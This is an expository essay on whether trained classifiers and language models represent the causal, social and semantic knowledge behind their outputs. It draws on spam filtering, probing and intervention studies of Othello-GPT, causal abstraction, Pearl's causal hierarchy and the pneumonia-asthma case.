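# Whether trained classifiers can represent the causal and social knowledge behind their outputs

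## What a trained classifier learns and what it is given

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to a category, or gives each of several categories a probability. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count recognising faces, sorting mail and grading homework as classification. Machine-learning programs build classifiers from examples that people have already sorted. These examples record inputs and categories but seldom the reasons behind them, such as why a tissue sample is cancerous, why a borrower stopped paying, or what the words of a sentence refer to. Those reasons lie in causes, institutions and habits of language outside the data. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about how much of them a trained classifier can represent, and how to tell.

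A simple spam filter has few enough parts to follow by hand. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described one that he had built for his own mail. He took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and counted how often each word, header fragment or piece of formatting code occurred in each pile. From the counts he worked out, for each word, the probability that a message containing it is spam. "Sexy" came out at 0.99. "Lisp", a programming language that his correspondents often mentioned and spammers never did, got the minimum of 0.01. For a new message the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them as if they were independent pieces of evidence:

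p = (p₁ × … × p₁₅) / (p₁ × … × p₁₅ + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₅))

If an email contains two words with spam probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99, and there is no other evidence, the filter combines them into a 0.9997 probability that the email is spam. It treats anything above 0.9 as spam. Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and threw out no legitimate mail.

### Fitting a function to examples

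Most current classifiers get their numbers by a search, rather than by counting as Graham's program did. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the steps. Supervised training starts from pairs of an input, such as the text of an email, and a label, such as "spam". Engineers choose a family of functions from inputs to labels. They also choose a loss, a number that is large when a function's output is far from the label. The training program searches the family for a function with a low average loss on the training pairs. Engineers then run that function on a test set of pairs they held back, and if it does badly, they change the settings and train again.

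A common loss for classification is the negative logarithm of the probability that the function gave to the correct label. If the function gives "spam" 0.9 and the message is spam, the loss is −ln 0.9, about 0.11. If the message is legitimate, the loss is −ln 0.1, about 2.3. Now suppose that 70 per cent of the messages with one particular text are spam. A function that outputs p for that text has an average loss of

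−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.7. Overconfidence is expensive: at p = 0.99 the average loss is 1.39, against 0.61 at the minimum. So the best possible function gives, for each input, the true proportion of each label among such inputs, written P(label | input).

What a classifier learns depends partly on the loss it is trained to minimize. *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) lists the best possible predictor for several losses. When the loss only counts errors, that predictor returns the most probable label without the proportion of cases that have each label. A model trained on finite data only approximates the best possible predictor, so if that predictor could not help answer a question, the model can't either.

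The family of functions is now often a neural network, which Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, explain for beginners. A network consists of units in layers. The first layer holds the input as numbers and the last gives the output. Each unit in between computes one number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before:

aᵢ = max(0, Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ + bᵢ)

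Here wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from unit j to unit i, and bᵢ, the bias, shifts the threshold. Say a unit receives a 1 if the message contains "click" and another 1 if it contains "Lisp", with weights 2 and −3 and a bias of 0.5. "Click" alone gives an activation of 2.5. Both words together give −0.5, which the formula turns into 0.

Training sets the weights and biases, usually by gradient descent. The program calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, adjusts every weight a little to lower the loss, and repeats this many times. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

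People don't specify what each unit in a network's middle layers should detect. Donner and colleagues illustrate these units with detectors for paws and fur, but warn that real networks find patterns that people only afterwards perceive as features. Single weights are even harder to interpret. Freiesleben and colleagues compare two models of school grades. In a linear model that predicts a pupil's mathematics grade from the Portuguese grade, the coefficient of 0.77 measures the strength of the association. A three-layer network with more information about each pupil has a much lower test error (a mean squared error of 8.9 against 16.0), but a high value for one of its weights may raise, lower or not affect the predicted grade, depending on all the other weights. They conclude that such a model represents its subject only when taken as a whole.

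A good score on a test set shows that the function has captured regularities common to the training and test data, but not where those regularities come from. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) trained an image network from scratch to detect breast-cancer metastases in patches of lymph-node tissue from one Dutch hospital. They judged its outputs against pathologists' annotations, measuring the probability that a random metastatic patch gets a higher score than a random healthy one, where 0.5 is chance. The network reached 0.98 on held-out slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on 34,904 patches from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently.

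Pizzochero and Ratti infer that the network captured some regularities of the first hospital's procedures and some of the disease. This is a reasonable inference from a small drop, but the two scores do not show which regularity any one output depended on. The staining is part of the data-generating process, the events and practices that produced the inputs and labels. Moving to a hospital with different procedures is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

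### Language models as classifiers

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the model reads "so long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) treats next-token prediction as classification over the whole vocabulary, with each token as a category.

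No person has to write the labels. Each label is the token that came next in the training text, so *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) can describe next-token training as supervised learning. Each step raises the probability of the actual token, and because the probabilities must add up to 1, the combined probability of the others falls. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) restates the target by grouping identical contexts. If a context occurs ten times in the training text and "all" follows it six times, the target for "all" is 0.6. This is again P(label | input), where both the label and the input are text.

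The loss does not depend on what tokens mean. When the correct word is "huge", the loss depends only on the probability the model gave "huge", not on whether the rest went to "enormous" or "Tuesday". If a model learns to treat "huge" and "enormous" alike, it does so because the two words appear in similar contexts.

Predicting text is only the first of four training stages in Jurafsky and Martin's account. Engineers then train the model on instructions with good responses, next on pairs of answers where one is preferred, and finally on problems with checkable solutions. The finished model is still a classifier in form, because it outputs a probability for each possible next token, but these probabilities no longer simply approximate proportions in a body of text.

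### Three things that "why this output?" can ask

Suppose Graham's filter correctly puts an advertisement with bright red lettering in the spam folder. One explanation describes what the model computed. The message contains "ff0000", the web code for bright red, which has a high spam probability in the filter's table, and the combined probability for the message came out above 0.9.

The filter gave the colour code "ff0000" a high spam probability because it was common in Graham's 4,000 spams and rare in his ordinary mail. It turned out to be as good an indicator of spam as any pornographic term. A filter trained on the mail of a web designer whose colleagues send each other colour codes would have given it a lower probability.

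Neither answer explains why such messages are spam. Graham's explanation is that spam is profitable because sending it costs almost nothing, even though at best 15 recipients in a million respond, compared with 3,000 in a million for a mail-order catalogue. Senders write loud sales pitches because these raise the response rate. The table contains none of this information, and the filter works without it.

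A classifier's computation and the regularity it relies on can change independently. A neural network could reach the same verdict on the red advertisement by a different computation. If advertisers stopped using red lettering, the regularity behind Graham's table would disappear, but the table would stay the same until he retrained the classifier.

Stein and Raidl distinguish ignorance about what a trained function computes from ignorance about its training. "Prediction opacity" is not knowing which real-world patterns the function encodes. "Learning opacity" is not understanding how training produced the function. They argue that learning opacity remains even with full access to the training process, partly because small differences in the starting weights can lead to very different results.

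The more common mistake is to read an explanation of the model as an explanation of the world. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that explanation methods normally explain the model. In their example, a method marks "age" as important to a loan model. Age may have no relation to default, and the model may be using it to subtract age-related variation from other variables that do predict default. A bank would then be wrong to read the result as a fact about borrowers, even though the method had correctly found a variable the model relies on.

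Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe the same structure as a chain. The first link runs from the phenomenon to the model, and the second from the model to the explanation, which is a model of a model. The second link can also fail, because post-hoc explanations (those a separate method produces after training) are often simplifications that hold only near a single case (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019, *Explaining Explanations in AI*).

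### Background knowledge

Background knowledge consists of facts that are not in the input but explain why an output is correct or what it means. Causal knowledge is the part that concerns what produces what, and therefore what would happen if someone intervened. The economics of spam is an example. According to Graham, anything that cuts the response rate will leave fewer businesses that find spam worth sending.

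Social knowledge concerns practices, rules and institutions. Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes a widely used blocklist, defines spam as unsolicited bulk email and calls it "an issue about consent, not content". By that definition, the same newsletter is spam to someone who never asked for it and ordinary mail to a subscriber.

Semantic knowledge is knowledge of what words and other signs stand for, such as that "ff0000" means red. Graham's filter lacked this kind of knowledge about the word "enter". It scored the word at 0.91 because it mostly occurred in instructions for unsubscribing, and it gave the same score in one message he examined where the word had a quite different and innocent use.

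These kinds of knowledge overlap. "Unsubscribe" is strong evidence of spam partly because some senders feel that state laws oblige them to explain how to cancel. A full explanation of the number a classifier assigns to the word would include a legal rule, its effect on what businesses write, and the word's meaning.

### Absent, unlearned and unused

A model can lack background knowledge because that knowledge is missing from its training data. In the newsletter example, if the data consist only of message texts and labels, no function of the text can classify both copies correctly, and the best available output is the proportion of recipients who did not subscribe. Doing better would require a record of who signed up, because a larger network would still have only the text as input.

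Labels can carry some of the information that the inputs leave out. Graham wanted each user to train a personal filter with a "delete-as-spam" button, and a person who presses it knows whether the mail was welcome. The data then record the user's judgment but not the reason for it. What is missing also depends on the data set. Jurafsky and Martin report that open language models train mainly on snapshots of the web, and Graham's essay is a web page. A language model's training text may well explain the economics of spam in plain English, though they appear nowhere in Graham's table of words.

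Other knowledge is present in the data, but the training procedure does not extract it. Graham's filter stored probabilities for single words only. It gave "offers" a spam probability of 0.96, although he expected "special offers" to have a probability of 0.99 and "approach offers" (as in "this approach offers") 0.1 or less. One spam got through because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and the name of a friend, and he thought that pairs such as "setup fee" and "money back" might have caught it. A classifier that used word pairs could have learned their probabilities from the same 8,000 messages.

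A trained model may also contain knowledge that plays no part in a given output. Graham's filter uses only fifteen words to classify each message. A sixteenth word also has a number in the table, but that number doesn't affect the result for that message. Anyone can see this by inspecting the filter, but in a neural network researchers need a probe, a small model trained to read a property off the activations, and then an activation intervention, which changes the activations to test whether the output depends on them.

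A single mistake is weak evidence about what a model lacks, because it is compatible with all of these. "ff0000" helped the program classify correctly even though the program contained no information about colour or advertising, so a correct output is also weak evidence about what a model has.

Views differ on how much background knowledge a classifier can hold. One position is that it holds only correlations. In *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2022) argue that a network built from associations between data and labels can answer "What if I see?" but not "What if I do?", much as a weather app predicts when it will rain without explaining why. Another position is that models can hold more under certain training conditions. Jurafsky and Martin partly support this when they write that language models acquire knowledge of the world by learning to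 predict the next word, though they do not say which conditions would yield causal knowledge. A third position is that what a model represents depends partly on its users. Holmberg and colleagues give this view some support by proposing that experts in a field should match a network's internal patterns to human concepts.

The first two positions differ on whether training a classifier to estimate P(label | input), which describes an association, means that its weights encode only associations. This does not follow, because a network might arrive at the right proportions of labels by internally modeling whatever produced them.

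## When an inner state represents something in the world

To find out whether a network models what produced its data, researchers need a criterion for when one of its inner states stands for something outside it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses three conditions from earlier work by Harding. A state R represents a property P in a task if R carries information about P, the system uses that information to do the task, and R can misrepresent P.

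The conditions only make sense after someone specifies P. Graham's spam filter stored 0.91 for the word "enter". The number carried information about whether a message was spam, and the filter used it. If P is that the message is spam, the number was wrong for the innocent message that used "enter" in another sense, but if P is how strongly the word was associated with spam in Graham's past mail, the number was accurate.

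Geiger and colleagues illustrate all three conditions with a task about pairs. The input is four objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both pairs differ, and "no" if only one pair matches. In a small network that they wrote by hand, two units deal with the second pair:

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The units h₃ and h₄ are both zero exactly when x₃ = x₄, so together they carry information about whether the second pair of objects matches. The later layers use this information to compute the answer. Suppose the first pair matches, the second differs, and an experimenter sets h₃ and h₄ to zero. The network then wrongly outputs "yes", and this error makes sense if the two units represent whether the second pair matches and are misrepresenting it as a match.

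### Testing for information

Researchers don't know in advance which units of a trained network to examine, so they train a probe to predict P from the activations. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, collects reasons from earlier studies why a high probe score can mislead. A powerful probe can learn the task itself. A network with random weights also preserves much of its input, so a probe can score well on a network that has learned nothing. The network may also never use the information the probe detects.

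In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed the control task as a check on powerful probes. Researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. The network was not trained to encode these labels, so a probe that scores well on them must be memorising them. A probe can also score well on a network with random weights, so researchers run it on an untrained copy of the network for comparison.

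Neither check shows how much of P was obvious from the input. Garg therefore places each score between a floor, the best score possible from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, the best score possible from all of it:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to combine the results of several studies, which requires inferring how much the studies' true effects differ. On data unlike the training data, the probe's score for one quantity in this calculation fell from 0.64 to 0.40 (where 1 is perfect) because the new data contained less information about the quantity, not because the network's representation had broken down. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered a similar share of the range between them, 0.78 before the shift and 0.82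 after it.

### Testing for use and for error

An activation intervention tests whether a network uses an inner state that represents P. If it does, changing the state to the value it has for a different P should change the output to match.

A failed intervention is weak evidence that the network does not use P, because the same information may reach the output by another path. A successful intervention can also mislead, because the edit may create activations that no real input produces, or the editing method may itself supply the information that changes the output.

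To find misrepresentation, researchers look for cases where the state represents P incorrectly and the output is wrong in the corresponding way. Deciding what counts as incorrect is partly a philosophical problem. Suppose a network treats one pair of different objects as a match. Geiger and colleagues point out that its inner state could be described as representing sameness and getting this pair wrong, or as representing "sameness, or this one odd pair" and getting everything right. The second description is more accurate about the network. To call the response an error, one has to prefer the simpler first description, and measurements of the network alone can't settle that choice. One might prefer it because it predicts better across cases, perhaps, or because the larger system treats the odd response as something to correct.

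### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. Players take turns placing black or white discs, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so a filled square stays filled but its colour can change many times.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. Its 60 tokens each stood for a square on which a player can place a disc. Nobody gave the network the rules, a picture of the board, or the fact that B4 and C4 are neighbours. The larger of two training sets held 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the trained network's top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. It can't have recalled whole games, because a version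 trained without games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games, chose an illegal move only 0.02 per cent of the time.

The moves determine the board, but working it out from them requires tracking every change of colour along the way. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on at least 20.4 per cent of squares, not much better than the 26.7 per cent error on an untrained network. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer reduced the error to 1.7 per cent.

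*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that a nonlinear probe, rather than the network, may have worked out the board. The baseline is partial evidence against this. The nonlinear probe was still wrong on 25.4 per cent of squares when applied to the untrained network, even though those activations also preserve information about the moves. A probe that could replay the game by itself should have done better.

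Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the board state that the probe reads. They picked a square and adjusted the activations step by step, without changing the weights, until the probe read a white disc as black, for example. They had to repeat this in several successive layers. In one example they show, the layer after the first edit restored the original colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting every move wrongly included or left out. The average over 1,000 cases was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the predictions without an edit. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could lead to the edited board, and the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. These impossible boards are the stronger test, since no training game contained them.

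Editing the inner state also makes the network misrepresent the board. The inner state then has a black disc on a square where the moves in the input put a white one, and the network predicts moves that are legal only on the false board. Errors that arise without an experimenter's intervention would be better evidence. Li and colleagues trained a version of the network on championship games, and it chose illegal moves 5.17 per cent of the time. If those moves were legal on the boards that a probe reads from the same activations, the wrong board would explain the errors.

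### "Mine" and "yours"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the network's code for the board could be read linearly. Linear probes trained to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move, were right on up to 99.6 per cent of squares. Li and colleagues had concluded that the code was nonlinear because they were looking for the wrong categories.

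The network's use of "mine" and "yours" explains why linear probes for colour had failed. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and no weighted sum of "mine" and "black's turn" can express that rule. The rules of Othello are the same for both colours, so a network that predicts legal moves only needs to represent whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is.

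| Probe | Network | Categories | Lowest error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Untrained | Black, white, empty | 26.7% | Li and colleagues |
| Nonlinear | Untrained | Black, white, empty | 25.4% | Li and colleagues |
| Linear | Trained | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | Li and colleagues |
| Nonlinear | Trained | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | Li and colleagues |
| Linear | Trained | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% | Nanda and colleagues |

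The linear code also made the interventions much simpler. To change a square, Nanda and colleagues added a single vector to the activations x in each layer:

x′ = x + αd

Here d is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at that square, and α sets the size of the edit. Changing a disc's colour this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

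The network seems to have more than one way to predict legal moves, and only some of them use its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. As the board fills up, fewer squares are empty and each of them is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule about empty squares and their neighbours may be enough. Editing the represented board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, though, with 0.112 errors against 1.988.

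Later work has mostly strengthened the original finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can recover the board even from a one-layer version. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and found that the models learned similar features of the board.

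Other researchers have examined how the code is organised. Using 64 separate probes does not capture the fact that squares and colours are distinct concepts, so *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) looks for what the probes' directions have in common. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as updating its internal board and then using it to predict moves. This description is useful for the middle game but fits the endgame less well. *MetaOthello* (2026) varies the rules, so the same list of moves leads to different boards and a network has to distinguish the games.

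Whether this amounts to a "world model" depends on the definition. *MetaOthello* reports that interpretability researchers have converged on a modest one: an internal representation from which the hidden state of the process that generated the data can be reconstructed. Othello-GPT meets this definition. A stricter definition also requires that the representation be usable for other tasks, which researchers test by examining what a network relies on when it learns something new.

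### Can any network match any algorithm?

Many researchers now describe interventions like these in terms of causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language that would keep interpretability research from producing "just-so" stories. Researchers start with a simple algorithm for the task and a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm abstracts the network if intervening on the network and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then intervening on the algorithm. A common test is the interchange intervention, in which researchers run the network on one input, replace part of its state with the same part from a run on another input, and check that the output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

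The choice of map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations matters a great deal. When Geiger and others trained a network on the task about pairs, they could not match the variables to separate groups of units, but they succeeded after rotating the space of activations, which is a linear operation. This raises the question of how complicated a map we should allow.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task abstracts any network that solves the task, so passing the test doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. The proof's main assumptions are fairly mild: no layer loses information about the input, and for each possible output, every layer has some state that leads to it. Roughly, the result holds because a sufficiently powerful map can recover the whole input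 from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and write back whatever state produces the required output.

The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that cannot do the task. After a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango, a model should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tried to match a simple algorithm for such sentences to language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the larger models had learned the task. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size before training, when their weights were still random. So a perfect score on interchange interventions can come from the map alone.

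One reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues found that the success of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's performance did, as one would hope. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, and they say they cannot formally justify their intuition that the result favours linear codes. Another problem is that some networks store information nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that encode a symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the vector's direction.

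A better reply, in my reader's terms, asks whether the map works on cases it was not fitted to.

Sutter and colleagues tested the mango map on sentences with names absent from its training data, and it failed. They take this to mean that generalisation should be central to such analyses. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that questions about implementation are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction.

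The Othello results do well by this standard. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps directly on the outputs that the interventions were meant to produce, whereas the Othello probes were trained only to read the board, not to change the moves. The interventions could therefore have failed, but they changed the moves correctly, even on impossible boards. The later edits were also simple, since they only added a vector.

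*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even a perfect match between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented. Locating the variables also requires an alignment that assigns each one its own part of the network.

### Does the whole model represent its target?

Philosophers of science usually ask about representation in another sense. A map represents a city because people can use it to learn about the city, regardless of the map's internal workings. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, calls this the relational sense and contrasts it with the functional sense, in which a representation is an inner mechanism with identifiable effects on behaviour. Probes and interventions concern the functional sense, but scientists who want to learn about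 tumours or proteins from a network need it to represent them in the relational sense.

Duede argues that deep networks represent their targets relationally, because their inputs and outputs denote features of the world, such as a person's height or weight. The open question is how finely they represent those targets. In a simple linear regression, nearly every term stands for something in the target. At the other extreme are highly idealised models, such as one that treats a fluid as points on a two-dimensional grid changing in discrete steps. This model reproduces large-scale flow, but real fluids have no such grid. Duede places deep networks near this end, since there is no general reason to think that their units and layers correspond to parts of the target.

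One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts the formation energy of materials from the elements in them. Its developers saw that an early layer grouped elements by their place in the periodic table, and concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede objects that this assumes what it needs to show. The grouping is evidence for only one of the three conditions, information. Researchers could test for use by shifting an element's activations towards another group and checking whether the predicted energy changes as a chemist would expect.

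Othello-GPT shows that networks can contain fine-grained representations, since particular directions in its activations correspond to particular squares on the board. This doesn't refute Duede, who claims only that nobody should assume such a correspondence without evidence for the case at hand.

Emily Sullivan defended a more generous view in 2023. She compared machine-learning models to toy models such as Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation, in which counters move if too few of their neighbours are like them. No city works like that, but the model supports the true claim that even mild preferences for similar neighbours can make cities prone to segregation. On this view, a model represents its target if there is a key for translating facts about the model into true claims about the target, even if the two don't resemble each other. Sullivan adds that people who reject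 this account can still accept that idealised models help us understand what is possible, but that anything more depends on outside evidence linking the model to its target.

Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, replies that scientists do not use networks in this way. Someone who reasons with Schelling's model treats the counters as people and the board as a city, and draws conclusions by thinking about those parts. With a typical network, the user just reads off the output and applies it to the world. The inference has only the form "the model yields P, so C is true of the target", and no shared practice gives meaning to the network's internal parts.

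That is a problem for accounts that treat representation as a mapping between model and target. "Deflationary" accounts, which tie representation to whatever practices justify inferences from one to the other, are more flexible. But Kieval thinks they face a dilemma. If the practices must include interpreting the model's parts, ordinary networks don't qualify as representing their targets, but if any inference from one thing to another is enough, representation becomes trivial.

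In Kieval's view, probes are not enough because they only explain the network. They can show that it uses information about some feature of the world, but scientists may still be unable to use the network to reason about the world.

Kieval's own proposal is based on the network's architecture. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is designed to push its estimated distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality, under which the distance between two of them cannot exceed the sum of their distances to a third. Constraints like this use knowledge of the target to shape what the network can learn. Kieval calls this "indirect characterization". It gives scientists some reason, though not a conclusive one, to think that the trained network has captured real structure, even if they can't say what each part means. They have less reason to think so when a generic network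 is applied to the same data.

Li and colleagues deliberately gave Othello-GPT as few built-in assumptions as they could, and it still developed an internal code for the board. This suggests that architecture does not settle whether a network represents something in the world. The researchers could compute the true board for every position and use it as labels to train a probe, yet even with complete knowledge of the game, they first looked for the wrong categories. A scientist looking for an unknown cause of a disease has no such labels, so a constraint from theory may be the best evidence available, although it rules out only the structures that the theory already forbids.

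## Why the same predictions fit different causal explanations

Othello-GPT learned to model the board behind its data. In medicine or commerce, though, several different processes can produce the same data, even if a change in someone's actions would have different effects under each. A classifier that predicts well may then not help determine which process produced the data.

### Three levels of causal questions

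The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts the questions people ask about causes into three levels. Questions of association are about what one observation indicates about another. In an example from *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, and a shop can work out how much more likely from its sales records. Questions of intervention are about what would happen if someone took an action, such as doubling a price. The shop can't answer that from sales records alone, because customers would react to the new price. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether a headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

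*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines all three levels with a structural causal model. The model consists of equations that give each variable's value from its causes, and probabilities for background factors that the equations leave unexplained. To compute the effect of an intervention, written do(X = x), one replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. To compute a counterfactual, one first uses what actually happened to narrow down the background factors, then makes the replacement.

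The main example is an invented drug. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Nearly all of the resistant patients, and nobody else, have high blood pressure. Doctors usually prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure and rarely to others. Among patients who take it, all the resistant ones survive and all the others die. Without the drug, 70 per cent of resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive.

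P(survive | drug) = 0.74 and P(survive | no drug) = 0.32

P(survive | do(drug)) = 0.25 and P(survive | do(no drug)) = 0.40

The first line describes the patients' records, in which the drug looks excellent because doctors mostly give it to the people it helps. The second line describes what would happen if a health official gave the drug to everyone or to no one. A classifier trained on the records would learn the first line. Its predictions would be right for a patient whose doctor had prescribed the drug in the usual way, but they would badly mislead the official. We can also use the equations to answer counterfactual questions. For example, only about 2 per cent of the patients who went without the drug and died would have survived with it.

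### The causal hierarchy theorem

Anyone who knows the equations can answer questions at every level, but researchers usually have only data. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost any structural causal model, the facts at one level are not enough to answer every question at the next. They call this the causal hierarchy theorem.

In the drug example, whether a patient gets the drug depends on blood pressure and some background factors. Suppose we rewrite the equation for survival so that it uses those factors directly instead of the drug. Every patient still gets the same treatment and has the same outcome, so the records are identical. But in the rewritten model the drug has no effect, and 44 per cent of patients survive whether everyone takes it or no one does.

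A lack of correlation is also an unreliable guide to causation. In another of their models, treatment and recovery are statistically independent in the data, yet giving everyone the treatment would raise the recovery rate from 50 to 75 per cent.

Experiments answer questions about interventions but can leave questions about counterfactuals unanswered. Suppose that in a large trial, half the treated patients and half the untreated patients recover, and the rest die. These results would fit a treatment that affects nobody, but also one that saves half of the patients and kills the other half. If a treated patient died, the first explanation implies that the patient would have died anyway, and the second implies that the treatment killed them.

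"Almost" here means that if a structural causal model were drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability that a lower level determines everything at a higher level would be zero. Exceptions exist, for instance among deterministic systems, but they matter only for the step from interventions to counterfactuals, because associations never answer every question about interventions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) reaches the same conclusion about that step and describes causal assumptions as a way of restricting attention to a smaller set of models.

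The theorem guarantees that the data leave some causal questions open, but a particular question may still have an answer, especially for someone with knowledge beyond the data. The theorem also does not measure how much information is missing. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures this for a specially constructed family of systems with n variables. A description of fixed length can be enough to answer every observational question about such a system, while the answers about interventions need a number of bits that grows with n². This is a worst case, and the gap may be smaller in real systems.

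### Two worlds with the same records

In two invented worlds, a hospital gives intensive care to every pneumonia patient who has asthma. In world A, asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous, but intensive care lowers the risk by more than asthma raises it. In world B, asthmatics have a slightly lower risk than other patients, and intensive care makes no difference to them.

| Patients | Deaths in world A | Deaths in world B | In the records? |
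|---|---|---|---|
| Asthmatics in intensive care | 10% | 10% | Yes |
| Other patients under usual care | 12% | 12% | Yes |
| Asthmatics sent home | 30% | 10% | No |

The best possible classifier gives asthmatics a 10 per cent risk and others 12 per cent in both worlds, so testing it on more patients from the same hospital would not reveal which world it came from. If engineers start from the same weights and train on the same records in the same order, they get the same network in both worlds, so probes and activation interventions could not tell the two apart either.

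Suppose the hospital uses the classifier to decide who can safely go home. Asthmatics have the lower predicted risk, so the hospital sends them home first. Of 1,000 asthmatics sent home, about 300 die in world A and 100 in world B.

Recording each patient's care would not fix this, because every asthmatic had intensive care and the new column would only repeat the asthma column. The hospital needs outcomes for asthmatics who went home. If it chose 100 asthmatics by lottery to send home, it could expect about 30 deaths in world A and 10 in world B, a large enough difference to notice. If doctors instead chose the 100 mildest cases, perhaps only 10 would die even in world A, and the records would look like those from world B.

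Even a perfect trial would not show exactly what share of world A's asthmatics who survived in intensive care would have died at home, only that it is between 22 and 33 per cent. The share is 22 per cent if intensive care never kills anyone who would have lived at home, and 33 per cent if everyone who dies in intensive care would have lived at home.

### The rule that asthma lowers risk

In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a problem with a less accurate system that produced readable rules. It learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

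The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor. But Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that they thought the rule was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals admitted most asthmatics with pneumonia at once, possibly straight to intensive care, and people with asthma probably also noticed breathing trouble sooner and sought help earlier.

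The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have corrected this, for example by retraining without asthmatics, but they could not know what similar patterns the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but as a single visible weight that they could change.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features for each. Of these patients, 10.86 per cent had died. They fitted a model that adds up separate contributions to the log odds of death:

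ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. A doctor can look at them all. On 4,352 held-out patients, the model had a 0.858 probability of giving a random patient who died a higher score than a random survivor. Logistic regression reached 0.843, random forests 0.846 and boosted trees 0.849, so the readable model was no less accurate than the others here.

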